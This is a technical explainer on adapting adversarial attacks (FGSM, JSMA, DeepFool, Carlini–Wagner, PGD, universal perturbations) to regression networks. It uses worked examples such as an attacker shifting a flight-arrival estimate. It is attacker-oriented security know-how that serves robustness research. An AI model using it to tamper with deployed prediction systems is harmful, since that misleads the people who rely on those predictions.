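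The success of such a crude calculation led Goodfellow and colleagues to argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. It divides a network's inputs into regions where the network is exactly linear, and reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, with significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The network is therefore not exactly linear between the two images, but the linearisation could still be useful, since a path may cross many regions whose slopes hardly differ. For a regression attack, the difference between the predicted and actual shifts matters more than the number of regions crossed.

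### The same step on a one-output regression network

Regression networks usually train on the squared loss, L = (f(x) − y)². With one output, the chain rule gives

∇L = 2(f(x) − y)g,

and FGSM becomes

e = ε · sign(f(x) − y) · sign(g).

The factor sign(g) is the ℓ∞ Jacobian attack. The factor sign(f(x) − y) determines whether the attack uses that perturbation or its reverse. For the earlier flight, whose estimate was four minutes too low, the attack lowers the prediction further. The size of the error does not affect the perturbation, so training on the absolute error instead would give the same result.

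Gupta and colleagues test both signs of the perturbation on the real network, which can find a larger error than FGSM does when the clean error is small. Suppose the network predicts 129 minutes for a flight that takes 130 and, because of curvature, one perturbation lowers the prediction by 6 minutes while its reverse raises it by 12. FGSM lowers the prediction because it is already too low, and the error grows to 7 minutes. Testing both signs would select the reverse perturbation, which gives an error of 11 minutes.

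The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant, the fast gradient value method, that uses the raw gradient instead of its signs. (The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) gives this formula as FGSM.) On a one-output regression network, the raw gradient points in the same direction as the ℓ2 Jacobian attack or in the opposite direction. However, its length is proportional to the clean error. With equal g, a flight with an error of 0.1 minutes would receive a perturbation 40 times smaller than one with an error of 4 minutes. An attacker should therefore rescale the perturbation to the budget.

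### Why does the loss gradient vanish without the true value?

For a network with several outputs, Balda and colleagues write the gradient of the squared loss as

∇L = −2Jᵀ(y − f(x)).

If the attacker doesn't know y and substitutes f(x), the bracketed term is zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack has no direction. The same happens when the network has only one output.

The squared shift, ‖f(x + e) − f(x)‖², has its minimum of zero at e = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives an attack starting from that point no direction to follow. The Jacobian attack avoids this by linearising the network before squaring. The resulting term, ‖Je‖², describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction away from e = 0.

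In regression, using the network's own prediction as the target always makes the difference between prediction and target exactly zero, which leaves the attacker no direction to follow. Classifiers rarely have this problem. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) note in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that, for both the squared loss and the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to the network's final scores has the form "prediction minus target". But a classifier's prediction is a list of probabilities, while its target is a definite label. If it gives three classes the probabilities 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, and the attacker takes the first class as the label, the difference is (−0.1, 0.07, 0.03), which still provides a direction. The difference is zero only when the classifier is completely certain.

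Balda and colleagues repair the attack by computing the gradient at a random point x + d within the budget instead of at x. If d is small, the output there differs from f(x) by about Jd, so the gradient is approximately

2JᵀJd.

With one output, this equals 2(g·d)g, so the random start d affects only the sign of the attack. The attack raises the prediction if d raised it and lowers it otherwise. An attacker who wants the larger of the two shifts still has to test both signs.

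Attacks on classifiers also use random starts, but for other reasons. *Adversarial Examples* describes a randomised form of FGSM designed to defeat networks trained on FGSM examples, and Balda and colleagues mention that randomness makes the perturbations more varied when they serve as training data. In regression, when y is unavailable, the attack cannot begin without a random start. Some networks don't need a substitute for y. An autoencoder, for example, learns to reproduce its input, so its correct output is known (y = x) and its loss gradient is normally available.

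### Several outputs and half a round of power iteration

With several outputs, the loss gradient is 2Jᵀr, where r = f(x) − y is the clean error, and FGSM takes the sign of each entry. Power iteration looks for the leading singular vector by multiplying a trial input direction by J, which gives an output direction, and then by Jᵀ, which gives an input direction again, repeating both steps until the direction settles. The loss gradient uses only the multiplication by Jᵀ, applied to r instead of an output direction produced by J.

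The previous section compared Jᵀr with the leading singular vector under an ℓ2 budget, for Jacobian rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and a clean error r = (3, −1). The same trade-off appears under an ℓ∞ budget. The FGSM perturbation, e = ε(1, −1), adds more error than the ∞→2 Jacobian attack, e = ε(1, 1), when ε is below 0.25, and less when ε is above 0.25. At any ε, FGSM moves the output only a third as far from the clean prediction as the Jacobian attack does.

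With a random start d, the gradient is 2JᵀJd, so a single gradient computation multiplies by both J and Jᵀ and completes a full round. If d points along the first input in the example, it is 45 degrees from the leading singular vector. JᵀJd points along (25, 20), which reduces the angle to about 6 degrees. Its signs are (1, 1), so an ℓ∞ step already reaches the best corner. Only a start exactly along (1, −1) would make no progress, and a random start almost never lies in that direction.

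Roth and colleagues tested how closely real attacks follow the leading singular vectors. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set and attacked it with ten steps of projected gradient ascent, which brings the perturbation back within the budget after each step. For 200 test images, they computed the singular vectors of the Jacobian of the network's last hidden layer and measured the angle between each vector and the perturbation. The perturbations aligned strongly with the leading vectors and less with each later one. This held for every training method they tried, but not when they compared the perturbations with the singular vectors of a random network.

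They also explain why a single gradient step approximates the leading vector poorly. A single backward pass would find that vector if it started from the matching output direction, but the loss supplies a different direction, and finding the matching one generally takes several rounds. They think this is why training a network on single-step attacks does not protect it sufficiently against iterative ones.

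The measurements come from classifiers and a hidden layer, so they are only indirect evidence about regression. The theory transfers more directly because its loss, the ℓq distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, uses no label and is exactly the shift that a regression attacker wants to maximise. For a piecewise linear network and a budget small enough to stay within one linear region, Roth and colleagues prove that the gradient attack on this loss becomes power iteration for the p→q operator norm as the step size grows without limit. The proof shows that the two procedures are equivalent, but not that either reaches the maximum. In the NP-hard cases, such as ∞→2, both can stop at a suboptimal corner.

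If the network has only one output, the gradient already lies along the Jacobian's leading singular vector, so repeated steps can improve on FGSM only by correcting the sign or following the network's curvature.

### Saliency maps

JSMA limits how many inputs change and, much more loosely, how far each one moves. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute the full Jacobian of a classifier's outputs, which they call the forward derivative and write with one row per input. They then use it to score each input by how much changing it would help switch the label to a chosen class k.

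For input i, let aᵢ be the derivative of the output for class k and bᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The score, or saliency, is

S(i) = aᵢ|bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and S(i) = 0 otherwise.

The condition on aᵢ ensures that increasing the input does not lower the output for class k, and the condition on bᵢ ensures that it does not raise the sum of the other outputs. A second map reverses both conditions and finds inputs to decrease.

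The attack is a greedy loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Calculate the saliency of every input that may still change.
3. Change the input with the highest saliency by a fixed amount θ.
4. Repeat until the network chooses class k or the number of changes reaches its limit.

On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the saliency-map attack produced the chosen label in 97.1 per cent of cases and changed an average of 4.02 per cent of the pixels, or about 32. In one version, θ, the amount added to each selected pixel, is 1, which is the full range of a pixel. The linearisation is unreliable for changes that large, so it is important to recompute the Jacobian after each one.

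For images, Papernot and colleagues select two pixels at a time, because few single pixels meet both conditions. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, so it fails the second condition. Another has a = −0.5 and b = −6, so it fails the first. Their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, satisfy both.

These numbers cannot be derivatives of probabilities. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives with respect to any input add up to 0, and bᵢ must equal −aᵢ. The two conditions are then the same, and the saliency is aᵢ². The attack would rank the inputs by the gradient of the probability of class k, just as the ℓ1 attack ranks the inputs of a one-output regression network by the gradient of its output. The product aᵢ|bᵢ| and the search for pairs make a difference only if the attacker differentiates the raw scores before the network converts them into probabilities.

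### Which part of JSMA suits regression?

The loop requires no labels. Papernot and colleagues write it for any desired output and let the attacker define other saliency maps for other aims. They introduce it on a small network with one continuous output, trained to imitate the logical AND of two inputs. The network outputs 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The forward derivative spikes between these two points, so the attacker can use it to find where a small input change has a large effect.

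Inputs can also be ranked in regression, as they are in saliency-map attacks. The natural score for input i is the length of column i of the Jacobian, as in the 1→2 solution. Repeating that attack and recomputing the Jacobian after each change gives a JSMA-like attack on several inputs. Because regression has no label to change, the attack needs a new stopping rule, such as stopping once the output has shifted by at least t.

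With one output, ranking inputs by the length of their Jacobian columns is optimal in the linear approximation. If the attacker may change k inputs by up to ε each, the k inputs with the largest absolute derivatives produce the largest shift. With several outputs, this ranking can fail because the columns may point in different directions. Suppose three inputs have the columns (5, 0), (0, 4.9) and (4, 0). Changing the two inputs with the longest columns by ε each shifts the output by a distance of 7.0ε, but changing the first and third shifts it by 9ε. A better score would measure how much each column adds to the shift already achieved.

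Regression generally has no equivalent of the competition between classes, because a regression network's outputs are separate quantities. A classifier compares its outputs, so lowering the other scores helps an attack as much as raising the chosen one. But if an attack on the flight network raises both the arrival time and the fuel figure, the higher fuel figure doesn't cancel the later arrival. Applying the JSMA conditions would exclude every input that raises both, although these inputs may be the most damaging.

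An attacker may still want to treat outputs differently, for example to alter the arrival time without a suspicious change in fuel. In the toy flight network with Jacobian rows (2, 7) and (3, 3), the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1) raises the arrival time by 0.5 and leaves the fuel figure unchanged. Changing either input alone would also change the fuel figure, so this perturbation can't be found by ranking inputs individually.

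### DeepFool and the smallest step that shifts a prediction

FGSM fixes the perturbation's size in advance, whatever its effect on the output, while DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start with a two-class classifier whose label is the sign of a single score f(x). If the score is linear with gradient g, the shortest path to the boundary runs along g, and the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is −f(x)g/‖g‖2². If the score is nonlinear, the attack takes this step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the sign changes. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to the linearised boundary of every other class and steps towards the nearest boundary.

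A regression network has no boundary, but the attacker can create one at f(x) + t. The function f(x′) − f(x) − t is negative at the clean input and zero where the prediction has risen by t. In the linear approximation, the smallest step to that point has size

t / ‖g‖p*,

where ℓp* is again the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. This is the earlier formula for the largest shift, ε‖g‖p*, solved for ε. The step itself is

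eᵢ = t · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(p*−1) / (‖g‖p*)^p*.

For g = (3, −4) and a shift of 1, the ℓ2 step is (0.12, −0.16), with length 0.2. The ℓ∞ step changes both inputs by about 0.143, and the ℓ1 step lowers only the second input, by 0.25. Balda and colleagues observe that for a given norm, the fixed-budget and smallest-step solutions point in the same direction and differ only in size. Their printed formula for the smallest step has p* − 1 in place of the last exponent, which would give the wrong size.

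They also derive a quick test of whether an attack is feasible, and it adapts easily to regression. If ε‖g‖p* is less than t, no perturbation within the budget can shift the linearised prediction by t. Averaging t/‖g‖p* over a test set therefore gives a rough estimate of the budget an attacker needs, using one backward pass per example.

One step rarely shifts the prediction by exactly t, because the network's function is curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that in the two-class case their procedure is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. Suppose a network has one input and computes f(x) = x², and an attacker starting at x = 1 wants to raise the prediction from 1 to 2.25. The gradient is 2, so the first step is 1.25/2 = 0.625, which overshoots to a prediction of 2.64. The gradient there is 3.25, and the next step brings x back to about 1.505. A third step brings it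 almost exactly to 1.5. The smallest perturbation that reaches the target is 0.5, so the first step was a quarter too large.

The original stopping rule would have ended this search after the first step, because the prediction had already crossed the boundary. Overshooting matters less for a classifier, and the attack even enlarges its final perturbation by 2 per cent to ensure that it crosses. A regression version should continue until the prediction is close to f(x) + t. The result still need not be the smallest perturbation, because a curved network may reach the same prediction at a nearer point in another direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee the smallest perturbation for classifiers either.

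In the DeepFool paper's tests on image classifiers, DeepFool needed much smaller perturbations than FGSM. The average perturbation on a digit classifier was 0.2 times the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 1.0 for FGSM. On the GoogLeNet photograph classifier, it was 0.0019, compared with 0.047. The comparison favours DeepFool because perturbations were measured by ℓ2 length, whereas FGSM works with an ℓ∞ budget. FGSM also used one ε for the whole data set, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images, while DeepFool fitted the perturbation size to each image. DeepFool was slower, taking 800 milliseconds per image on GoogLeNet, compared with 80 for FGSM.

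With several regression outputs, the smallest step depends on whether a single output or the whole output vector must shift by t. If shifting any one output is enough, the attacker picks the row of J with the largest dual norm, just as an attacker on a classifier picks the nearest class boundary. If the ℓ2 distance between the clean and perturbed output vectors must reach t, the smallest ℓ2 step has length t divided by the largest singular value of J. In the example with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the smallest ℓ2 step is t/6.40 for a single output and t/6.71 for the output vector.

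### Two targeted attacks for regression

Meng and colleagues adapted two other classifier attacks to shift a prediction upward by at least t. Both minimise the hinge loss

max(f(x) + t − f(x′), 0),

where x′ is the perturbed input. The loss is the amount by which the prediction still falls short of its goal, and it becomes zero once the prediction gets there. At the clean input it equals t and its gradient is −g, so these attacks need neither the true value nor a random start to find a direction. Moving the target away from f(x) removes the flat spot that stops the squared loss.

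CW-R adapts an attack by Carlini and Wagner from 2017. The original penalises a classifier when the score of the chosen class is below the highest of the others. CW-R replaces this penalty with the hinge loss and minimises

‖x′ − x‖2 + c · max(f(x) + t − f(x′), 0).

The ℓ2 distance keeps the perturbation small, and the constant c sets how much weight the attack puts on reaching its goal relative to minimizing that distance. Inputs must stay between 0 and 1, so CW-R writes x′ as ½(tanh ω + 1), which always lies in that range, and adjusts ω by gradient descent. An outer loop chooses c by binary search, decreasing it after a success and increasing it after a failure. The attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

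In a linear network, c determines whether the attack changes the input at all. Moving a distance s along g adds s to the size of the perturbation and reduces the shortfall by s‖g‖2. If c is less than 1/‖g‖2, the reduction is too small to justify the added distance, and the best solution is to leave the input alone. If c is greater, the best solution is to continue until the shortfall is zero, at s = t/‖g‖2. For g = (3, −4), the threshold is c = 0.2. Above the threshold, CW-R has the same solution as the regression form of DeepFool, as long as the limits on the inputs don't interfere. One of the two models that Meng and colleagues attacked was ridge regression, which is linear, so the formula would have given the smallest perturbation directly. The search is more useful for their neural network, whose gradient changes as the input changes.

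IFGSM-R adapts an iterative form of FGSM that aims at a chosen class. It starts at x and repeats the update

x′ ← Clip(x′ − α · sign(∇ℓ)),

where ℓ is the hinge loss, α is the step size and Clip limits the change in each input to ε. Since the first gradient is −g, the first step is the ℓ∞ Jacobian attack in the upward direction, with size α instead of ε. Later steps use the gradient at the new point. Once the prediction reaches f(x) + t, the loss and its gradient are zero and the input stops moving, so in a nearly linear network the overshoot is at most about α‖g‖1.

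Meng and colleagues set α to 0.001 and the number of iterations to 25, and tried values of ε from 0.001 to 0.03. Their pseudocode makes 26 updates, which can change an input by at most 0.026, so raising ε above 0.026 had no effect. When IFGSM-R fails, the attacker should check whether the number of steps limited the perturbation before concluding that the budget ε is too small.

Both attacks move the prediction in only one direction. To lower it, the attacker reverses the sign of the output. The hinge loss also doesn't penalise overshooting, so it doesn't suit an attacker who wants an exact value, such as an arrival estimate of 140 minutes. Minimising (f(x′) − 140)² suits that goal better because its gradient can be used to move the prediction towards 140 from above or below.

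| Attack | Function differentiated | Norm | Steps | Regression counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | training loss | ℓ∞, at most ε | one | ε · sign(f(x) − y) · sign(g) for one output; ε · sign(Jᵀr) for several |
| Projected gradient ascent | training loss | ℓp, at most ε | many | gradient steps on the output shift from a random start, which approximate power iteration |
| JSMA | all class outputs | number of changed inputs | one per changed input or pair | repeated ranking of inputs by the length of their Jacobian columns |
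| DeepFool | differences between class scores | smallest ℓp, usually ℓ2 | until the label changes | Newton steps towards f(x) + t, with a first step of size t/‖g‖p* |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | distance plus a penalty on class scores | smallest ℓ2 | many, for each value of c | CW-R, with the hinge loss as the penalty |
| Iterative FGSM with a chosen class | loss for the chosen class | ℓ∞, at most ε | many | IFGSM-R, with the hinge loss |

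## What if the network is too large or too curved for the formula?

The closed-form attacks need the whole Jacobian, which may not fit in memory for a large network. They also find the worst perturbation only where the linearisation is accurate, and a strongly curved network may deviate from its linearisation even for perturbations well within the budget.

### Multiplying by a Jacobian without storing it

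Balda and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder for colour images of 680 by 480 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the network has almost a million inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian has about 9.6×10¹¹ entries. (They give around 8×10¹¹ because they round the number of inputs down to 9×10⁵.) At four bytes per entry, the matrix would fill almost four terabytes. Computing it row by row would take nearly a million backward passes for a single image.

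An attack can often work without computing the individual entries of the Jacobian J. Power iteration uses J only to multiply vectors, and software can compute these products directly from the network.

The Jacobian-vector product Jv is the rate at which the outputs change as the input moves in the direction v. Forward-mode differentiation computes it during a forward pass by calculating each layer's output and that output's rate of change. The vector-Jacobian product Jᵀu is the gradient of the single number u · f(x) with respect to the input, so one backward pass computes it. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), v = (1, 0) gives Jv = (3, 4), the first column, and u = (1, 0) gives Jᵀu = (3, 0), the first row. For the autoencoder, each product involves vectors of about four megabytes and takes roughly as long as a few forward passes.

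Some software offers only backward passes. Khrulkov and Oseledets describe how to compute Jv with two of them. The first pass computes Jᵀu for a placeholder vector u. The inner product of Jᵀu with v is a linear function of u, and the second pass computes its gradient with respect to u, which is Jv. In the example with v = (1, 0), the inner product is 3u₁ + 4u₂ and its gradient is (3, 4), which equals Jv. The first step of their printed algorithm differentiates with respect to the wrong variable, which would return f(x) instead of Jᵀu.

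### Power iteration

As before, each round of power iteration multiplies the trial direction by J, then by Jᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1. The table shows two rounds on the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), starting from (1, 0).

| Rounds | Direction | Angle from the leading singular vector | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 45° | 5 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | 6.3° | 6.672 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | 0.7° | 6.708 |
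| Limit | (0.707, 0.707) | 0° | 6.708 |

The starting vector (1, 0) is an equal mixture of the two singular vectors, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Each round multiplies the first component by its squared singular value, 45, and the second by 5, so the unwanted second component shrinks by a factor of nine relative to the first.

For any matrix, this factor is (σ₁/σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values, so convergence is slow when they are close. If σ₂ is 99 per cent of σ₁, shrinking the unwanted part a hundredfold takes about 230 rounds. An attacker has little reason to run that many, because a perturbation along the second singular vector already shifts the linearised output by 99 per cent of the maximum. The attack depends on how much the perturbation is stretched, which settles sooner than its direction. Ten rounds on the autoencoder take twenty products, instead of nearly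 a million backward passes.

### Power iteration for other norms

Khrulkov and Oseledets use a more general power method for budgets and output measures other than ℓ2. It relies on a function that acts on each entry of a vector separately:

ψᵣ(v) = sign(v) · |v|^(r−1).

One round replaces the trial perturbation z with

ψₚ*(Jᵀψq(Jz))

and rescales it to ℓp size 1, where p* is again the dual exponent of p. The product Jz is the output shift, and ψq converts it into the output direction in which the ℓq norm grows fastest. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives the matching gradient at the input. Then ψₚ* picks the perturbation that goes furthest along that gradient for its ℓp size, exactly as in the formula for a network with one output. When p and q are both 2, neither function changes anything and the ordinary method remains. For the ∞→2 case, which has no closed form, a round is simply

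z ← sign(JᵀJz).

A round never reduces the linearised shift. The shift is a convex function of z, so it lies on or above its tangent, and the round moves to the point where the tangent is highest. But the iteration can stop at a corner that isn't the best. For the earlier Jacobian with rows (6, 1, 3) and (0, 5, −3), the greedy rule found an output change of length 10.2, while the best possible is 11.3. From z = (1, 1, 1), the product JᵀJz is (60, 20, 24), which has the same signs as z, so the method stops immediately, also at 10.2. From (1, 1, −1) the product is (24, 44, −12), and the method stops at 8.9. It reaches 11.3 only from (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), or from their reversals. An attacker should therefore run it from several random starts and keep the best result.

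The closed form for the ∞→∞ norm compares the rows of J, and each row takes a backward pass to compute. With a million outputs, the power method takes less computation. Khrulkov and Oseledets set q to 10 as a smooth substitute for ∞ and find that about 60 rounds give good accuracy.

### One perturbation for many inputs

An attacker who cannot compute a new perturbation for every flight or image may want a universal perturbation, a single vector e that shifts the outputs for most inputs. Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians of several inputs into one tall matrix and apply the power method to it. The matrix's leading (p, q)-singular vector maximises the sum of ‖J(xⱼ)e‖q^q over the inputs xⱼ. Multiplying the stack by a vector only requires the separate products for each input, so the attacker doesn't need to store the full matrix. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that storing it would take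 about 30 terabytes for 64 photographs and an early layer of the VGG-19 image classifier.

The attack targeted hidden layers of three classifiers, using the same 64 photographs each time and changing each colour value by up to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each perturbation was then added to all 50,000 photographs in the data set that the 64 came from. With the best layer for each network, the perturbation changed the predicted label for 60 per cent of the photographs on VGG-19, 52 per cent on VGG-16 and 44 per cent on ResNet50. On VGG-19, a perturbation computed from only 16 photographs changed the label for 56 per cent.

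A larger singular value did not reliably mean more changed labels. Attacking a VGG-19 layer with a singular value of 785 changed 60 per cent of labels, while attacking a later layer with a value of 3,064 changed 52 per cent. This is unsurprising, since the layers that follow can amplify or cancel a change in a hidden layer. A regression attacker can avoid this problem by stacking the Jacobians of the network's final output, because that output is what the attacker wants to shift. These tests don't show how well this works on regression networks, because they counted changed labels and did not measure shifts in the output.

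With one output, the leading singular vector of the stacked gradients can also raise some estimates while lowering others. Suppose two flights have gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1), with an ℓ2 budget of ε. The leading singular vector is (1, 0), and a step of size ε along it raises one estimate by 2ε and lowers the other by 2ε. An attacker who wants every flight to look late should instead use the one-output formula with the average gradient, which is (0, 1) here. This raises both estimates, but only by ε.

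### Attacks without exact gradients

Someone who can run a network but not differentiate it can estimate the Jacobian by finite differences. Column j is approximately

(f(x + h·uⱼ) − f(x)) / h,

where uⱼ changes only input j and h is a small step. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, tried this with h = 0.001 in their attacks on two classifiers of handwritten digits. The attacks performed almost exactly as well as with the true Jacobian, and Beerens and Higham conclude that they work equally well in a black-box setting.

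That seems plausible for small regression networks too, since their outputs are numbers, not just labels. It takes one clean run of the network plus one run per input, which means 11 runs for the flight network's ten continuous inputs, 785 for a 28 by 28 image, and almost a million for the large autoencoder. One run beyond the clean one is enough to estimate Jv for any chosen v, but Jᵀu has no similar shortcut, so power iteration on a large network still requires backward passes.

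The step h must be small enough to avoid averaging over the network's curvature, but large enough that rounding doesn't hide the change in output. In single-precision arithmetic, numbers around 126 are about 0.000008 apart. If an arrival estimate rises by four minutes per unit of delay, a step of h = 0.001 changes it by 0.004, which is easily measurable. A step of 0.000001 would change it by only 0.000004, less than the gap between neighbouring numbers. If the airline's website rounds arrival times to whole minutes, even h = 0.001 will almost always return a derivative of zero.

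An attacker may instead be able to run backward passes but find them too slow. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) predict the input gradient from a network's internal values during the forward pass, using a linear model fitted beforehand to exact gradients of the same network. In their attacks on language models, prediction was much faster than computing the exact gradients but often led to fewer successes.

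### How far does the linearisation hold?

For a smooth network there is a bound on the linearisation's error. Suppose that within the budget the Jacobian changes by at most β per unit of distance:

‖J(a) − J(b)‖2→2 ≤ β‖a − b‖2.

Now move the input in a straight line from x to x + e. After a fraction t of the way, the Jacobian differs from J(x) by at most βt‖e‖2, so the output's rate of change differs from J(x)e by at most βt‖e‖2². Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

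‖f(x + e) − f(x) − J(x)e‖2 ≤ (β/2)‖e‖2².

The linear shift grows in proportion to the budget, while the possible error grows with the square of the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Jacobian attack achieves a shift of at least ε‖J‖2→2 − βε²/2, and no perturbation can exceed ε‖J‖2→2 + βε²/2. With a norm of 5 and β = 10, a budget of 0.1 gives a range from 0.45 to 0.55, so the attack is close to the best possible. At a budget of 1, the range is 0 to 10, and the bound no longer guarantees any shift. The earlier example f(x) = x² has β = 2 and an error of exactly e², so the bound can't be tightened in general. In a real network, β is hard to determine, and its largest value within the budget may come from a small region that the attack never enters.

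Taking several short steps, with a new Jacobian each time, reduces the error. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, prove that τ gradient steps of size α cannot raise an attack's loss by more than α times the sum of the gradients' lengths, plus βτα²/2, where β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes. If an attacker divides a distance of ε into T equal steps, the last term becomes βε²/(2T), so taking ten steps instead of one cuts it to a tenth. Balda and colleagues found that repeating the linearisation also strengthened their attacks on image networks. Short steps only make the predictions accurate along the path, which can still end at the wrong point.

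An attacker could instead model the curvature directly. In *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022) used second derivatives to do this for classifiers. They warn that computing these derivatives, or even multiplying by them, can take too much time and memory. Their basic method also failed from some starting points, so they begin with first-order steps and use second derivatives only to refine the result.

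The smooth bound does not apply to ReLU networks, whose hidden units compute max(0, ·) as in the toy flight network. Their Jacobian is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border, so no finite β exists. The linearisation is exact until the perturbation switches a hidden unit on or off. After that, the error can grow quickly. At x = (0, 1), the toy network's arrival time rises at a rate of 2 as the delay x₁ increases. When x₁ passes 1, the unit h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) switches off and the rate jumps to 6. If the delay increases by 2, the linearisation predicts a shift of 4, but the true shift is 8. The error equals the change in slope, 4, times the distance past the kink, 1.

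The derivative is undefined exactly at a kink, but this is a smaller problem because inputs rarely land there and software returns some value anyway. Beerens and Higham had no trouble with it in their tests, and replacing a smooth activation with ReLU had little effect on their attacks.

### A flat spot next to a steep slope

A ReLU network can also have a gradient of zero at an input from which a short move changes the output a great deal. Suppose an arrival estimate depends on one standardised input, the departure delay, as follows:

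f(x) = 120 + 100·max(0, x − 0.1) − 100·max(0, x − 0.2).

The estimate is 120 minutes up to x = 0.1, rises to 130 at x = 0.2 and stays there. At x = 0, both hidden units are off and the gradient is zero. The Jacobian attack therefore predicts that no perturbation within a budget of 0.3 changes the estimate, but raising x by 0.2 adds ten minutes. Taking more gradient steps from x = 0 doesn't help, because each step has length zero.

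### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) addresses both curvature and flat spots, with repeated steps for the one and random starts for the other. When the aim is to increase a loss, the steps actually go uphill, but the name has stuck. For a regression network and the ℓ2 output distance, the procedure is:

1. Pick a random perturbation e within the budget.
2. Run the network on x + e and compute the shift s = f(x + e) − f(x). An attacker who knows y can use the error f(x + e) − y instead.
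3. Run a backward pass to obtain the gradient of ‖s‖2², which is 2J(x + e)ᵀs.
4. Add a step of size α to e. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the step is α times the sign of each gradient entry. Under an ℓ2 budget, it is α times the gradient divided by its length.
5. Project e back into the budget. For ℓ∞, cut every entry beyond ±ε back to ±ε. For ℓ2, shorten e to length ε if it is longer.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and keep the perturbation with the largest shift so far.
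7. Start again from other random points, and keep the best result of all.

If the ℓ2 budget is 0.2 and a step leads to e = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, projection shortens it to (0.12, 0.16). Inputs with a natural range, such as pixel values, must also be clipped to that range.

The step size and the number of steps both matter. A random start may lie on the opposite side of the budget from the worst perturbation, up to 2ε away, so the step size α times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. Balda and colleagues instead take T steps of size ε/T from the clean input, so the perturbation never exceeds the budget and needs no projection. But it uses the whole budget only if every step goes in the same direction. Zou and colleagues show that the distance covered depends on the angles between the steps. If the steps are all at right angles to one another, T steps of size ε/T cover only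 ε/√T, which is a tenth of the budget for 100 steps.

PGD takes far more computation than a single linearisation. Running fifty steps from each of ten starting points requires 500 forward and 500 backward passes per input. The test data of Gupta and colleagues contains almost 740,000 flights, so attacking all of them would require almost 370 million passes of each kind.

PGD can still stop at a local maximum. Take f(x) = x² at x = 1 with a budget of 0.5. If the search starts slightly below 1, the shift is negative, and gradient steps make it more negative until x reaches 0.5. The shift there is −0.75, and no small move within the budget makes it larger in size. If the search starts slightly above 1, it reaches x = 1.5, where the shift is 1.25. With one output, the attacker can avoid this particular problem by running one search that raises the prediction and another that lowers it.

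With several outputs, local maxima occur even in a linear network. In the example with rows (6, 1, 3) and (0, 5, −3), PGD gets stuck at the corner ε(1, 1, 1), as the power method did, because each step moves the perturbation outside the budget and projection returns it to the same corner.

Restarts also help with the flat arrival estimate. A random start between −0.3 and 0.3 has a one-in-three chance of landing above 0.1, where it is either on the slope or already past it, and the attack then finds the full shift of ten minutes. Anywhere else, the gradient is zero and the attack finds nothing. The probability that ten starts all miss is 1.7 per cent. Restarts work this well only because there are few inputs. If x were the smallest of ten separate inputs, each with its own budget of 0.3, all ten would have to start above 0.1, and the chance of success would fall to about 1 in 59,000 per start.

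### When the gradients make a network look robust

A PGD attack may fail because the prediction is stable, or only because the gradients don't help the attack find an effective perturbation. Researchers call it gradient masking when a network appears robust because its gradients are zero, tiny or erratic.

Zou and colleagues give a clear example, which they call gradient disruption, in image classifiers rather than regression networks. They trained some networks in the usual way and others by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label and receives a reward if it is right. Under PGD, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell to 5 per cent for the usual network but only to 56 per cent for the reinforcement-learning network. The gradients explain the difference. In the usual network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. In the reinforcement-learning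 network, the cosine was about −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other, and the gradients were only about a sixth as long.

Other attacks removed most of this advantage. A version of PGD from the AutoAttack suite, which adapts its search as it runs, reduced the two networks' accuracy to 15 and 17 per cent. Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses no gradients, reduced both to about 12 per cent. Zou and colleagues also tried two sets of PGD perturbations on the network trained by reinforcement learning. Those computed on that network itself left it with 49 per cent accuracy, and those computed on the usual network left it with 8 per cent. An attacker who knew the network's weights therefore did worse than one who used another network's. Zou and colleagues accept that harmful perturbations still exist and are only harder to find. They recommend combining their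 method with training on adversarial examples. The combination lowered accuracy under PGD from 56 to 49 per cent but did much better against the AutoAttack version, Square Attack and the perturbations computed on the usual network.

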